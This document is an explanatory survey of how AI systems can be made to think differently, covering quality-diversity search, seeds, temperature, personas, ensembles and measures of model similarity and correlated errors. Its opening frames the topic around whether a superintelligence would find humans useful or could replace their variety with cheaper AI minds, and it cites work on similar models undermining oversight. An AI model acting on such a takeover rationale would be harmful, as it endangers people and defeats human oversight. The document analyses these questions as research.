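# Quality-diversity search and open-ended learning as ways to engineer cognitive variety in AI

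## What it means for AI systems to think differently

Quality-diversity search is a family of AI methods that look for a collection of good solutions that differ from one another, instead of a single best one. Several related methods also produce variety. Novelty search rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. Population-based training runs many learning systems in parallel and replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. Open-ended learning keeps generating new tasks so that new skills keep appearing. It is harder to tell how deep the variety goes. Two AI systems may give different outputs only because they drew different random numbers, or they may work the problem out in different ways, which is closer to what people mean when they say that two colleagues think differently.

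How differently AI systems can think bears on whether a world run largely by AI would have any use for humans. People reach conclusions by different routes and make different mistakes, so a group can be right even when most of its members are wrong. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, asked 73 human scholars and 25 language models to predict which features of academic papers are associated with a discussion of racial inequality. On the main predictors, the average human scored 0.411 and the average model 0.416, where 1 is a perfect match. Pooling the predictions within each group raised the humans' score to 0.584 but the models' only to 0.475. If such variety is valuable to whatever runs the world, that is an instrumental reason to protect humans. Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic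 Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, holds more generally that an advanced AI would tend towards coexistence for strategic reasons, and presents the idea as speculative. But the instrumental reason fails if variety takes few resources to manufacture. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even if varied perspectives do help a superintelligence, it could design a range of AI minds that are more diverse than humans and use less energy. The page doesn't name a technique for designing them, and quality-diversity search and its relatives are the obvious place to look for one.

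### Training, seeds and temperature

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine what the network does, and nobody sets them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a training procedure runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, shows the procedure in a limited domain. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how its network started with random weights and no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. For each board position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. AlphaZero plays against itself, looking ahead from each position before it moves. Training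 adjusts the weights to bring the estimate closer to the actual result and the move probabilities closer to the moves that looking ahead favoured. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion.

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pre-training, developers run it on a vast body of text for weeks or months, adjusting its weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. In post-training, they train it to imitate chosen examples and use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that people like or that a program can verify as correct, such as the answer to a sum.

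A neural network's starting weights are random, and the order of its training examples usually is too. A computer generates the random numbers for both with a formula that starts from a single number, the seed, and a different seed gives a different sequence. Two networks can therefore have the same design, data and training objective and still end up with different weights. Chance also affects what a language model writes, because software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

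The temperature setting controls how random that picking is. The software divides the network's raw scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities, which raises the ratio between any two options to the power 1/T. If a network gives one opening move four times the probability of another at a temperature of 1, the ratio falls to two to one at a temperature of 2 and rises to sixteen to one at 0.5. A higher temperature gives lower-ranked options a better chance against the top one, but it never changes their order.

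### Evolutionary search

Several methods for producing variety descend from evolutionary search, which keeps a population, or set, of candidate solutions and repeats a short cycle of steps on it. Evolutionary search does not need to adjust weights gradually to correct errors.

A simple chess program might judge positions by adding up points for pieces, safe kings and well-placed pawns. The population could be fifty copies of this program with different point values. A tournament gives each copy a score, its fitness. Selection keeps the ten highest scorers. A variation operator then makes forty new candidates from those ten, either by mutation (a bishop worth 3.0 becomes worth 3.2) or by combining the piece values from one parent with the pawn values from another. The ten parents and forty new candidates play the next tournament. The seed matters here too, because it determines which mutations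 occur.

Without intervention, this cycle tends to lose its initial variety. The descendants of one good candidate take over, and after enough rounds the fifty programs are near-copies of each other. To end with many different programs, a search has to reward or protect difference somewhere in the cycle.

### Five levels of difference

Chess is a convenient place to sort out what "different" can mean, because real programs differ at every level that matters.

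The shallowest difference between AI systems is in wording. One program writes a king's move from e1 to e2 as "e1e2", and another writes it as "Ke2", but both describe the same move. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) had to choose between these two notations when they taught a language model chess in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*.

Two programs may also differ in the answers they choose, but a single program can play different moves in the same position on two occasions. AlphaZero can pick its move at random, with probabilities proportional to how often its look-ahead search visited each option. During its training games, it frequently played each of the twelve openings most popular with humans. Someone watching two of those games might think they came from two players with different tastes, although the network and the method were the same.

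A system's strategy is the method it uses to reach an answer. The Stockfish of 2017 examined some 70 million chess positions a second, scored them with features that humans had written, and cut off any line of play it could prove inferior. AlphaZero examined 80 thousand a second, used its neural network to pick out the lines worth following, and lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. Stockfish now also uses a neural network to value positions, which reduces the contrast, but Dionisopoulos and colleagues note that its core search is largely unchanged. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) still treats Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source descendant of AlphaZero, as distinct families that explore moves and value positions differently. A DeepMind network uses a third method, playing at grandmaster level without looking ahead. All three may well play the same move when there is a simple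 forced win, so a difference in strategy can fail to show in the answer.

A prior is what a system favours before it has enough evidence to decide. In the AlphaZero paper, the "prior policy" is the network's move probabilities before any search. Search can overturn a bad prior if it has enough time, but without search the prior decides every move. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) ran two chess programs without search: Leela, which learned only from games against itself and has a reputation for an alien style, and Maia, which learned only from human games. Comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of their priors, because Maia was trained to match human moves and Leela to win. A cleaner test would compare two networks with the same objective, one trained on cramped positions and the other on open ones, on a kind of position that neither had seen.

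AI systems differ most deeply in their goals. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) applies one network design to two goals. Leela uses it to win, and its rating rose by more than 100 points as a result. Maia-3 uses it to predict what a human of a given strength would do, and picks the human's actual move 57.1% of the time. When a weak player is about to blunder away a queen, the blunder is the right output for Maia-3 but a terrible one for Leela.

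A difference at a deep level usually shows in some positions and not in others, while a difference at the surface reveals very little about what lies under it. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) reports that leading models, asked ten times for a proof, gave only Euclid's. Ten texts can be worded differently throughout and still use the same strategy. In what follows, surface variation means differences of this kind, which don't change how a system solves problems.

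### Three dimensions of variety in AI agents

The University of Pennsylvania philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that major discoveries will come from varied groups of AI agents and not from a single superintelligent one. They rely partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page about varied groups outperforming expert ones. They also propose a scheme, with three dimensions, for how developers could build in variety.

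Stochasticity is variety that comes from chance. One can produce it by running several copies of one model at a higher temperature, or with other settings that widen or narrow the pool of candidate tokens. If one copy repeats a common misconception, another may avoid it by sampling a less likely word.

Perspective is variety that comes from instructions. Given the same social crisis, a model prompted to reason as a neoclassical economist attends to incentives, while a copy of it prompted to reason as a political theorist attends to power. A chess example is *CHSM8* (2026), a single model that plays in the style given in a written description.

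Constitution is variety in the underlying model that comes from its training data or architecture. A model trained mainly on legal texts will relate concepts differently from one trained on biology. Singer and Garzino Demo also expect a transformer, the standard design for language models, to make different errors from a system that combines a neural network with symbolic logic.

They give most weight to constitution because they see limits in self-criticism. They argue that one model told to play devil's advocate against its own answer can't replace a committee, because the critique comes from the same learned probabilities as the answer. If the training data had a gap about some chemical interaction, the critique will generally have that gap too. The model produces the most likely objection for a model of its type, which may not address what is actually wrong with the answer. They make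 the same complaint about "mixture of experts" models, which send each token to a few of many internal sub-networks. The sub-networks train together on one objective and share much of their machinery, so they also share blind spots.

This argument is based on how models work rather than on experiments, and it is stronger for some errors than for others. A model may well catch an error caused by an unlucky sample on a second pass. If the error comes from a systematic gap, the model can't catch it without new information from outside, such as when a chess program looks ahead and finds that its first choice loses a rook. The same concern applies to groups of models. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) points out that agents with separate names may share models, data and systematic errors, so their agreement is weak evidence. Törnberg recommends drawing reviewers from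 different operators and model families, and recording which model each agent uses.

### How the dimensions line up with the levels

Random sampling mostly affects the first two levels, wording and chosen answer. It can also change the strategy, because one early word can commit the rest of a proof to a different route, but only if the model already gives that route a reasonable probability. In the primes example, it apparently did not. Sampling changes neither the model's weights nor its prior.

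Perspective is harder to classify because a prompt can change the model's strategy, give it another goal for the length of a conversation, and change which parts of its learning come into play, though it adds only what the prompt itself contains. Singer and Garzino Demo count the economist and the theorist as useful variety but deny that the devil's advocate is an independent check, which is in some tension with the fact that a request to play devil's advocate is also a perspective prompt. Both claims can be true if personas widen the range of ideas without making the errors independent, which is probably the best reading.

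Constitution is the dimension that affects priors, and a change of architecture may also alter strategy. Goals have no dimension of their own, although Singer and Garzino Demo mention training models on different objectives elsewhere in the paper. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists objectives, along with data and architecture, among the things that shape a model's assumptions about what is likely or relevant. Leela and Maia-3 are a good reason to include objectives, since they share a network design but Leela is meant to avoid blunders and Maia-3 is meant to reproduce the ones humans make.

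Models with different architectures may still favor the same ideas if they are trained on much the same text. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes that most current models learn mainly from human writing and pick up its fashions and omissions along with its knowledge. Variety of thought therefore has to be a deliberate design goal.

Training seeds are hard to place in this scheme. Changing the seed changes a model's weights, which might count as a difference in constitution, but it leaves the data, architecture and objective the same. Whether the resulting models favour different things has to be tested by experiment. Evolutionary search has no fixed place either. Its variation operator might reword a prompt, perturb the weights or redesign the architecture, and its selection step might reward winning, novelty or both. The level at which it produces differences depends on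 those choices, and on whether anyone can measure a difference in strategy or prior well enough to select for it.

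## Measuring whether two AI systems really differ

Researchers can compare two neural networks by examining their weights and the signals passing through them, or by examining their outputs. Comparing outputs works for networks of any design, including those whose weights are private. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, relying on an earlier argument that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes. Most studies of variety among language models also compare outputs, and their conclusions depend heavily on which features of the output they compare.

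### Text embeddings and the Artificial Hivemind

An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions. To compare two texts, researchers take the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when the directions coincide and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The calculation takes little compute and needs no human reader, so it has become the usual way to measure how alike language models are.

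In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity of models' responses to open-ended requests, which have many good answers. They gathered 26,000 requests from real chatbot conversations and chose 100 as test prompts. They sampled 50 responses to each prompt, at a temperature of 1.0, from each of the 25 models they report in detail. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair, while responses paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two models in the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

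The study's best-known example is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". To plot the 1,250 responses, Jiang and colleagues reduced each embedding to two numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The plot showed a large group of responses around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The paper at first called these two primary clusters, and a later wording calls them two prominent regions of the two-dimensional plot. The change matters because reducing the embeddings to two dimensions can hide much of the variation among responses.

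### What the re-analysis left standing

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, collecting 9,000 responses on 12 topics. The two plotted dimensions captured only 25 to 41% of the variation in the embeddings. When they ran clustering algorithms on embeddings that kept more dimensions, they found many more than two groups on every topic.

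A language model also recorded what each of the 750 time metaphors compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. There were also many rarer images, such as glaciers and candles. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some responses contain several metaphors.) So there was one dominant idea and no second cluster of comparable size.

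However, much of the tail comes from 132 responses that offered the user several metaphors to choose from, and only five of the 15 models produced such responses. Among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. The correction therefore makes the time metaphors look more uniform than the original description did. But time is an extreme case. In samples that the language model sorted by idea, the most common idea accounted for 68% of time metaphors and only 23% of nature metaphors.

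A more general objection to the 0.8 threshold is that a score above it doesn't establish that two responses share an idea. Two answers to one prompt share a topic, much of their vocabulary and a chatbot's tone, all of which raise their similarity even when their ideas differ. Random pairs of answers to different prompts share none of these, so they are a weak standard of comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering algorithm had sorted the ideas.

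Part of the original finding still holds. In the Hivemind data, 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 even under a sampling method intended to increase variety, roughly two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The preference for rivers also holds, and was even stronger, at 90.2%, in the responses that Jiang's team shared from 43 models. But neither team had a good set of human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a crowd of humans might do it nearly as often.

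Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared models with humans in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, though not on that prompt. They used 390 prompts in 13 languages, each with about three answers from human volunteers, and gave the same prompts to 23 open-weight models. The average similarity was 0.657 between answers from two different humans, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.857 between two answers from the same model.

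The models wrote about four times as much as the humans, which could distort the comparison. Davey and colleagues therefore cut the responses to 500 characters and also counted shared four-character sequences, which requires no embedding. The gap between one model and a group of humans remained. The gap between different models is less certain because they report it in only one embedding space, but it fits earlier work. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) found that language models' responses to standard creativity tests resemble one another more than humans' responses do, even after controlling for response structure. The convergence is probably real but smaller than the raw similarity scores suggest.

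### Variety within a model, between models and in the pool

A single figure for a collection of responses can hide where the variety comes from. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this with two forests that each contain the same 50 species. In one forest, every small plot has all 50, while in the other, each plot has only one species, which changes from plot to plot. Counting the species across the whole forest gives 50 in both cases.

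Each language model can be treated like a plot in an ecological survey. Variety within a model is the spread of its repeated answers, variety between models is the distance between their typical answers, and pooled variety is the spread of all the answers. If most of the variety is within models, sampling one model repeatedly may be enough to get a more varied set of ideas, whereas variety between models is a reason to consult several.

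One of the measures that Schaeffer and colleagues use is the average dissimilarity over all pairs of responses. If every model contributes equally, this pooled figure is exactly the sum of the figures within and between models. Averaged over the 12 topics, the figure within models was 0.191 and the pooled figure was 0.341, which leaves 0.150, or about 44% of the total, for differences between models. This share is sizeable, but it describes the spread in embeddings, which reflects a model's habitual tone as well as its ideas.

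In a further experiment, the prompt told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The pooled spread of the embeddings rose by about 30%, but the effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ideas less weight, went from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could be due to chance. The count may have missed some new ideas, since the share of responses that fitted no common idea roughly doubled. Still, a researcher with only the embeddings would have reported a clear gain in variety when it was uncertain whether the models had any more ideas than before.

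### Similar meaning in different words

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, replaced the single embedding score with 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. They first compared embeddings with human judgement on 90 pairs of responses. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with people's ratings of shared meaning, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Matching the responses sentence by sentence raised the correlation to 0.606. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.140 with people's ratings of similarity in form, which was not statistically significant.

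The team then compared 18 models, putting all the measures on a common scale. A score of 1 means that answers from two different models differ no more than two answers from the same model, and a score of 0 means that they differ as much as answers drawn at random from the whole collection. Embedding similarity scored highest, at 0.905. Two measures of shared wording scored 0.505 and 0.341, and the phrases with which models open and close their answers scored only 0.115 and 0.101. Models tend to say similar things in different words, and each has its own way of opening and closing an answer, but most of that variation is superficial.

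The choice of measure also affects whether models seem to be growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the embedding distance between different providers' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the Hivemind prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

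Qiu and colleagues followed five families of models from 2024 to 2026 and also saw the embedding distance between them shrink by 10%. But the sentence-by-sentence distance grew by 9.6%, and 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly showed the models moving apart. The largest increases were in closing phrases, opening phrases and range of vocabulary, which have little to do with how a model thinks. The sentence-level result is more interesting because it suggests that the detailed content of the answers also diverged, though the same method can produce different content.

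### Compression distance and the shuffled control

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to infer differences in the processes that produced the text. They collected 50 responses to each of the 100 Hivemind prompts from 38 models and used a file-compression program to compare the responses.

Compression shortens a file by exploiting its patterns. If two texts follow much the same patterns, a file that contains both will compress to little more than one of them alone. The distance between two texts is

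(compressed size of both together − smaller compressed size) ÷ larger compressed size.

Suppose two responses compress to 600 and 700 bytes separately and to 1,000 bytes together. Their distance is (1,000 − 600) ÷ 700, or 0.57. If they shared no patterns, they would compress to 1,300 bytes together, and their distance would be 1.

This raw distance partly reflects which characters a text contains. A response full of bullet points and emoji will be distant from plain prose, whatever the order of its characters. Tieman and Markou therefore made 20 copies of every response with its bytes shuffled, and measured the distances between these copies too. For each prompt, they fitted a line across all 703 pairs of models that used the shuffled distance to predict the real one. They then subtracted the predicted distance from the real one and called the result inferred generative-process diversity.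 A positive value means that two models arrange their text more differently than their choice of characters would predict.

The shuffled-copy control reversed the result. With accuracy held fixed, pairs of models that were further apart in raw compression distance shared slightly more of their mistakes (correlation 0.101), while pairs that were further apart in the remainder shared fewer (correlation −0.148).

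### Shared mistakes, corrected for chance

These correlations depend on a careful definition of a shared mistake. Plain agreement is not enough, because two accurate models will often agree by chance. In an example from Goel and colleagues, two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. Both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their records of success and failure will match 82% of the time even though they share only their accuracy.

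Tieman and Markou set aside the cases in which both models are right. Among those in which at least one is wrong, they find the share in which both give the same wrong answer. They then correct that share for chance:

corrected agreement = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected).

Imagine a test of 100 questions with four options each. Models A and B each get 20 wrong. Ten of those questions are the same for both models, and on 8 of the 10 they pick the same wrong option. At least one model is wrong on 30 questions, so the observed agreement is 8 ÷ 30, or 0.267.

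If the two systems' errors were independent, both would miss 4 of the 100 questions (20% of 20%), and 36 would be missed by at least one. Both would be wrong on 4 of those 36, or 0.111. If wrong picks were spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would match a third of the time, so the expected agreement is 0.037. The corrected agreement is (0.267 − 0.037) ÷ (1 − 0.037), or about 0.24.

But wrong options are rarely equally tempting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With 0.87 in place of one third, the expected agreement between A and B rises to 0.097, and the corrected figure drops to 0.19. To allow for this, Tieman and Markou use the other 36 models' answers to estimate how tempting each question's wrong options are, separately for each pair.

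The corrected figure doesn't account for how hard each question is, so A and B may have missed the same 10 questions, instead of the expected 4, because those 10 were hard. It also subtracts the effect of wrong answers that attract models in general, so two models can score zero and still share the misconceptions that all the others have. Such shared misconceptions can make a committee less reliable. On the Colombian questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The uncorrected errors therefore also matter when deciding whether to rely on a group of models.

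### What compression distance predicts

Tieman and Markou tested the 38 models on ten benchmarks, giving each model five attempts at every question. For each benchmark, they ranked the pairs of models by compression remainder and by corrected error agreement, then correlated the two rankings. They controlled for the embedding distance between the models, their average accuracy and the gap between their accuracies.

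The average partial rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, although the individual intervals for six of them included zero. Corrected error agreement fell by nearly half, from 0.167 in the closest band of pairs to 0.086 in the most distant. Sorting the pairs by embedding distance instead produced almost no change, from 0.141 to 0.139.

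The link is more impressive because the distances came from open-ended requests for things like metaphors and mottos, while the mistakes came from questions with definite answers. Similar wording in the test answers therefore can't have produced it.

The link is still weak. A correlation of −0.216 corresponds to about 5% of the variation in the rankings that remains after the controls, and even the most distant pairs shared more errors than chance would explain. The study is also observational and covers only pairs of models. Tieman and Markou leave it to later work to test whether a committee of distant models would do better than a committee of close ones.

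Compression distance also doesn't reveal the mechanism inside a model. Many different processes could have produced the same texts, and Tieman and Markou say they haven't recovered what the networks compute. The patterns may come from the weights, post-training, hidden instructions or sampling settings. Developers' style preferences could put models that reason identically far apart, if one developer rewarded short paragraphs and another long ones, or put models that reason differently close together. Shared training data might even explain the link with errors, since models trained on much the same data may write alike and fail alike without the writing revealing anything about how either model solves a problem.

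### Testing differences on other tasks

The most informative test available is whether a measured difference between systems predicts independent failure on other tasks. A researcher measures how far apart several systems are on one set of tasks, then checks whether the more distant ones share fewer mistakes on tasks of another kind. A difference only in phrasing should not help predict which physics questions two systems both get wrong, but a difference in strategies or priors often should, because a system may solve problems that defeat a method it doesn't use. In the data from Tieman and Markou, embedding distance does not predict independent failure, while the compression remainder predicts it modestly.

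The comparison has to hold accuracy fixed, because more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found across models from many developers. Random errors can also make two systems look more different than they are. A model that guessed blindly on a tenth of the questions would share fewer wrong answers with an otherwise identical copy, even though guessing isn't a new way of thinking. Running each system several times helps identify random errors, since a mistake that comes from a strategy or a prior should recur and a blind guess usually won't.

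The same test can apply when researchers claim that a search method has produced a hundred different programs. The search used some measure of difference to decide which programs to keep, so the programs will differ on that measure. Tasks that played no part in the search are a better check on whether they also differ in other ways.

However, measuring whether systems fail independently doesn't reveal differences in how they succeed. If two systems prove the same theorem by different routes, a researcher has to compare the proofs to count the distinct strategies.

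## The variety that seeds, temperature, personas and different developers provide

A search method that aims to produce varied AI systems has to do better than simpler ways of getting variety. Asking one model the same question again, perhaps at a higher temperature, takes the least compute. Giving the model a persona takes only slightly more. Fine-tuning a model several times with different seeds requires some extra training, and training it several times from scratch repeats the step that uses the most compute. Separate developers also pay for separate data, designs and staff, though querying their finished models is inexpensive.

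### Repeated sampling and temperature

The primes example comes from a larger experiment in which Kirsten and colleagues gave nine theorems to ten models, ten times each. GPT-5 sorted the proofs by approach, ignoring differences in wording. Most models soon stopped producing new approaches. In a second experiment, models answered requests such as one for a short article about a well-known physicist, for which Llama 4 picked Stephen Hawking 100 times out of 100. Across 36 such requests, ten responses from one model named only 2.9 different people on average.

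Drawing more samples brings diminishing returns because every sample comes from the same fixed probabilities. If a model takes an approach with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a model has three approaches to a proof, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Ten attempts will turn up 1.7 of them on average, and a hundred will turn up 2.6. An approach with a one-in-a-million probability will almost certainly not appear in either batch.

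A higher temperature makes rarer approaches only a little more likely. If a single token decided between two approaches, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 would reduce the odds in favor of the more likely one from ten to one to about five to one. In practice the effect can be even smaller, because a model may reach the same idea from many different openings. Kirsten's team ran Gemini 3 at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 and found little change in how many people it named. Asked for a story about a chemist, it chose Antoine Lavoisier at both 1.0 and 1.5. The higher temperature changed the framing and the prose, and the title went from "The Father of Modern Chemistry" to "The Man Who Relabeled the World".

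Repeated sampling does little to cancel a model's errors either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. The errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. If every pair of answers has correlation r, the average of n answers is as good as

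n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Thirty answers from one model are therefore worth about 1.10 independent answers, and thirty from different models would be worth 1.65. The exact correlations depend on how the analysis treats extreme values, but the gap between resampling a model and switching to another one remains.

A direct request for alternatives works better than temperature. When Kirsten's team followed each answer with "Can you suggest a different person?", ten responses named 8.2 different people on average, up from 2.9. Listing the earlier names as forbidden gave 7.8. But some models ran out of valid answers. After 100 rounds with a list of forbidden names, 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5 were wrong for the profession or invented. The team tried these requests only on naming people, not on proofs, so the results are evidence that a model has more answers available, but not that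 it has more strategies. Sampling alone seldom changes more than the wording and the choice of answer.

### Personas for generating ideas

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, compared personas with a human crowd. They asked 99 people for ten fitness products each, then ran the same task in 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o. In another 99 sessions, GPT-4o took the persona of a different fitness entrepreneur each time, such as the founder of Lululemon. A last set used ordinary personas drawn at random from a public collection, including a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding.

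To avoid relying on embeddings, Deng's team had a language model sort each idea by area of fitness, psychological need and type of product, which gave 810 possible combinations. The team also measured how quickly each participant reached new categories over the ten ideas.

| Participants | Different combinations | New categories per idea |
|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 1.020 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 89 | 1.023 |
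| GPT-4o, creative personas | 164 | 0.985 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 208 | 0.875 |

Within a session, plain GPT-4o explored as widely as a person did. Its sessions overlapped because they started from similar ideas, whereas people started from different ones. Ordinary personas made the starting ideas more varied but kept each session closer to its theme. The entrepreneur personas added less variety to the starting ideas, perhaps because the same articles tend to mention those entrepreneurs together.

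To reduce the influence of the first idea, the researchers told the model to draft ten short titles and revise them to be bolder and more distinct before writing them up. With this procedure and ordinary personas, 83 sessions covered 240 combinations, compared with 196 for 83 people. A similar procedure did not help people. Part of the model's gain may come from producing all ten ideas together, since the improvement over personas alone was smaller when it produced them one at a time.

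So personas can match or exceed a human crowd in the range of answers, at almost no cost. The study did not test whether the ideas were good or whether the sessions made different mistakes. The method also depends on giving each session a different persona, because a single shared instruction tends to create a new consensus. When *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan.

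Newer models may need personas more. In groups of ten sessions without personas, the first ideas from GPT-4o covered 8.71 categories on average, but those from the later GPT-5.6 Sol covered only 4.22. Groups of ten people covered 14.29.

### Fine-tuning one model with several seeds

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a narrower task. In *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model*, Kobayashi, Kiyono and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, with twenty seeds, then combined the resulting versions into ensembles of five by averaging their outputs. Averaging added only 0.86 points on a test of recognising paraphrases and 0.69 on a test of rating how similar two sentences are. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way from their shared starting point, so the versions remain similar. Removing a different 30% of the connections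 from each version raised the gains to as much as 1.52 and 0.94 points, but on several other tasks it damaged the individual models too much to be worthwhile.

Even large differences in fine-tuned weights can have similar effects on a model's predictions. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared 15 adapters, small sets of extra weights that here help a network predict brain activity. Adapters from different seeds changed the weights in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine of 0.026, but their effects on the predictions had a correlation of 0.934. The part of a prediction that was specific to one seed was noise, with essentially no correlation with the brain data.

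The seed can still matter for accuracy. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance across five seeds on one language task equivalent to a standard deviation of about four points. But a version that scores four points lower may have learned the same method less well.

The amount of training that models share seems to limit their variety. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small models together at first, then continued training each on differently ordered data. The later the models separated, the less they disagreed at the end of training, and this decline in disagreement followed a regular curve.

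### Training from scratch with several seeds

Networks with no shared training differ more. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained image classifiers from different random starting weights and counted the test images that two networks labelled differently. The networks reached similar accuracy but disagreed far more than successive versions of a single network during training. The researchers also made variants of a finished network, for example by shifting its weights in random directions or switching off some of its units. At a given accuracy, these variants were less diverse than separately trained networks. The results show that the networks gave different answers, but not whether they relied on different features of the images.

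Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that combining separately trained models also improves language modeling. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, which they reused several times, and trained models of 300 million weights that differed only in seed. The ensemble averaged its members' scores for each possible next token. They measured loss, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability. They estimated that the ensemble's loss would level off at 3.34 as they added members, while a single model's would level off at 3.43, however large it became. An ensemble of three small models already had a loss below 3.43.

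Kim's team explain the gain with an earlier theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that a single network tends to learn only one of several features that would each support a correct answer, and that the seed influences which. One network might recognise cars by their wheels and another by their headlights. Those would be different strategies, but Kim's team measured loss and did not check which features the networks had learned. They also trained one 300-million-weight model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement. Most of what the separate members contributed could therefore fit into one network the size of a single member.

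*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) provides the best evidence that a seed can change a prior. Yang and Park trained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models were given no map, so each had to form its own internal one. All 278 ended with a similar loss. Yang and Park then trained the models on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that join cities. In every training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test mixed the two groups.

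The training examples did not show how to handle mixed groups, so the result depended on the model being fine-tuned. Accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. For most models, changing the fine-tuning seed made much less difference than changing the original seed. Training two poor models to copy a good model's internal map raised their accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27, but training them to copy its outputs did not help.

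This is a real difference in priors, but not a very useful kind of variety. Of the 278 models, 216 fell in the lowest band, and they differed from the others mostly in the quality of their maps. A developer also can't choose a prior by choosing a seed, and the loss before fine-tuning did not predict well which models would succeed.

Differences between seeds also shrink as models grow. Ravanbakhsh's team measured disagreement as the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss. Based on their figures, a hundredfold increase in model size would leave between 40% and 69% of that disagreement. Errors that all the members share fall faster, so an ensemble removes a growing share of the remaining error. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models grow more alike late in training. They also found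 that the models agree less reliably on rare words than on common ones, so the seed seems to keep most of its influence where data are scarce.

### Models from different developers

Developers can change the data, the architecture and the training objective as well as the seed, so their models have more opportunity to differ. Sometimes the models differ in strategy. In Kirsten's study, the two Gemini models consistently used induction to prove Fermat's little theorem, a result about remainders and prime numbers, while the two GPT models tended to derive it from Euler's theorem.

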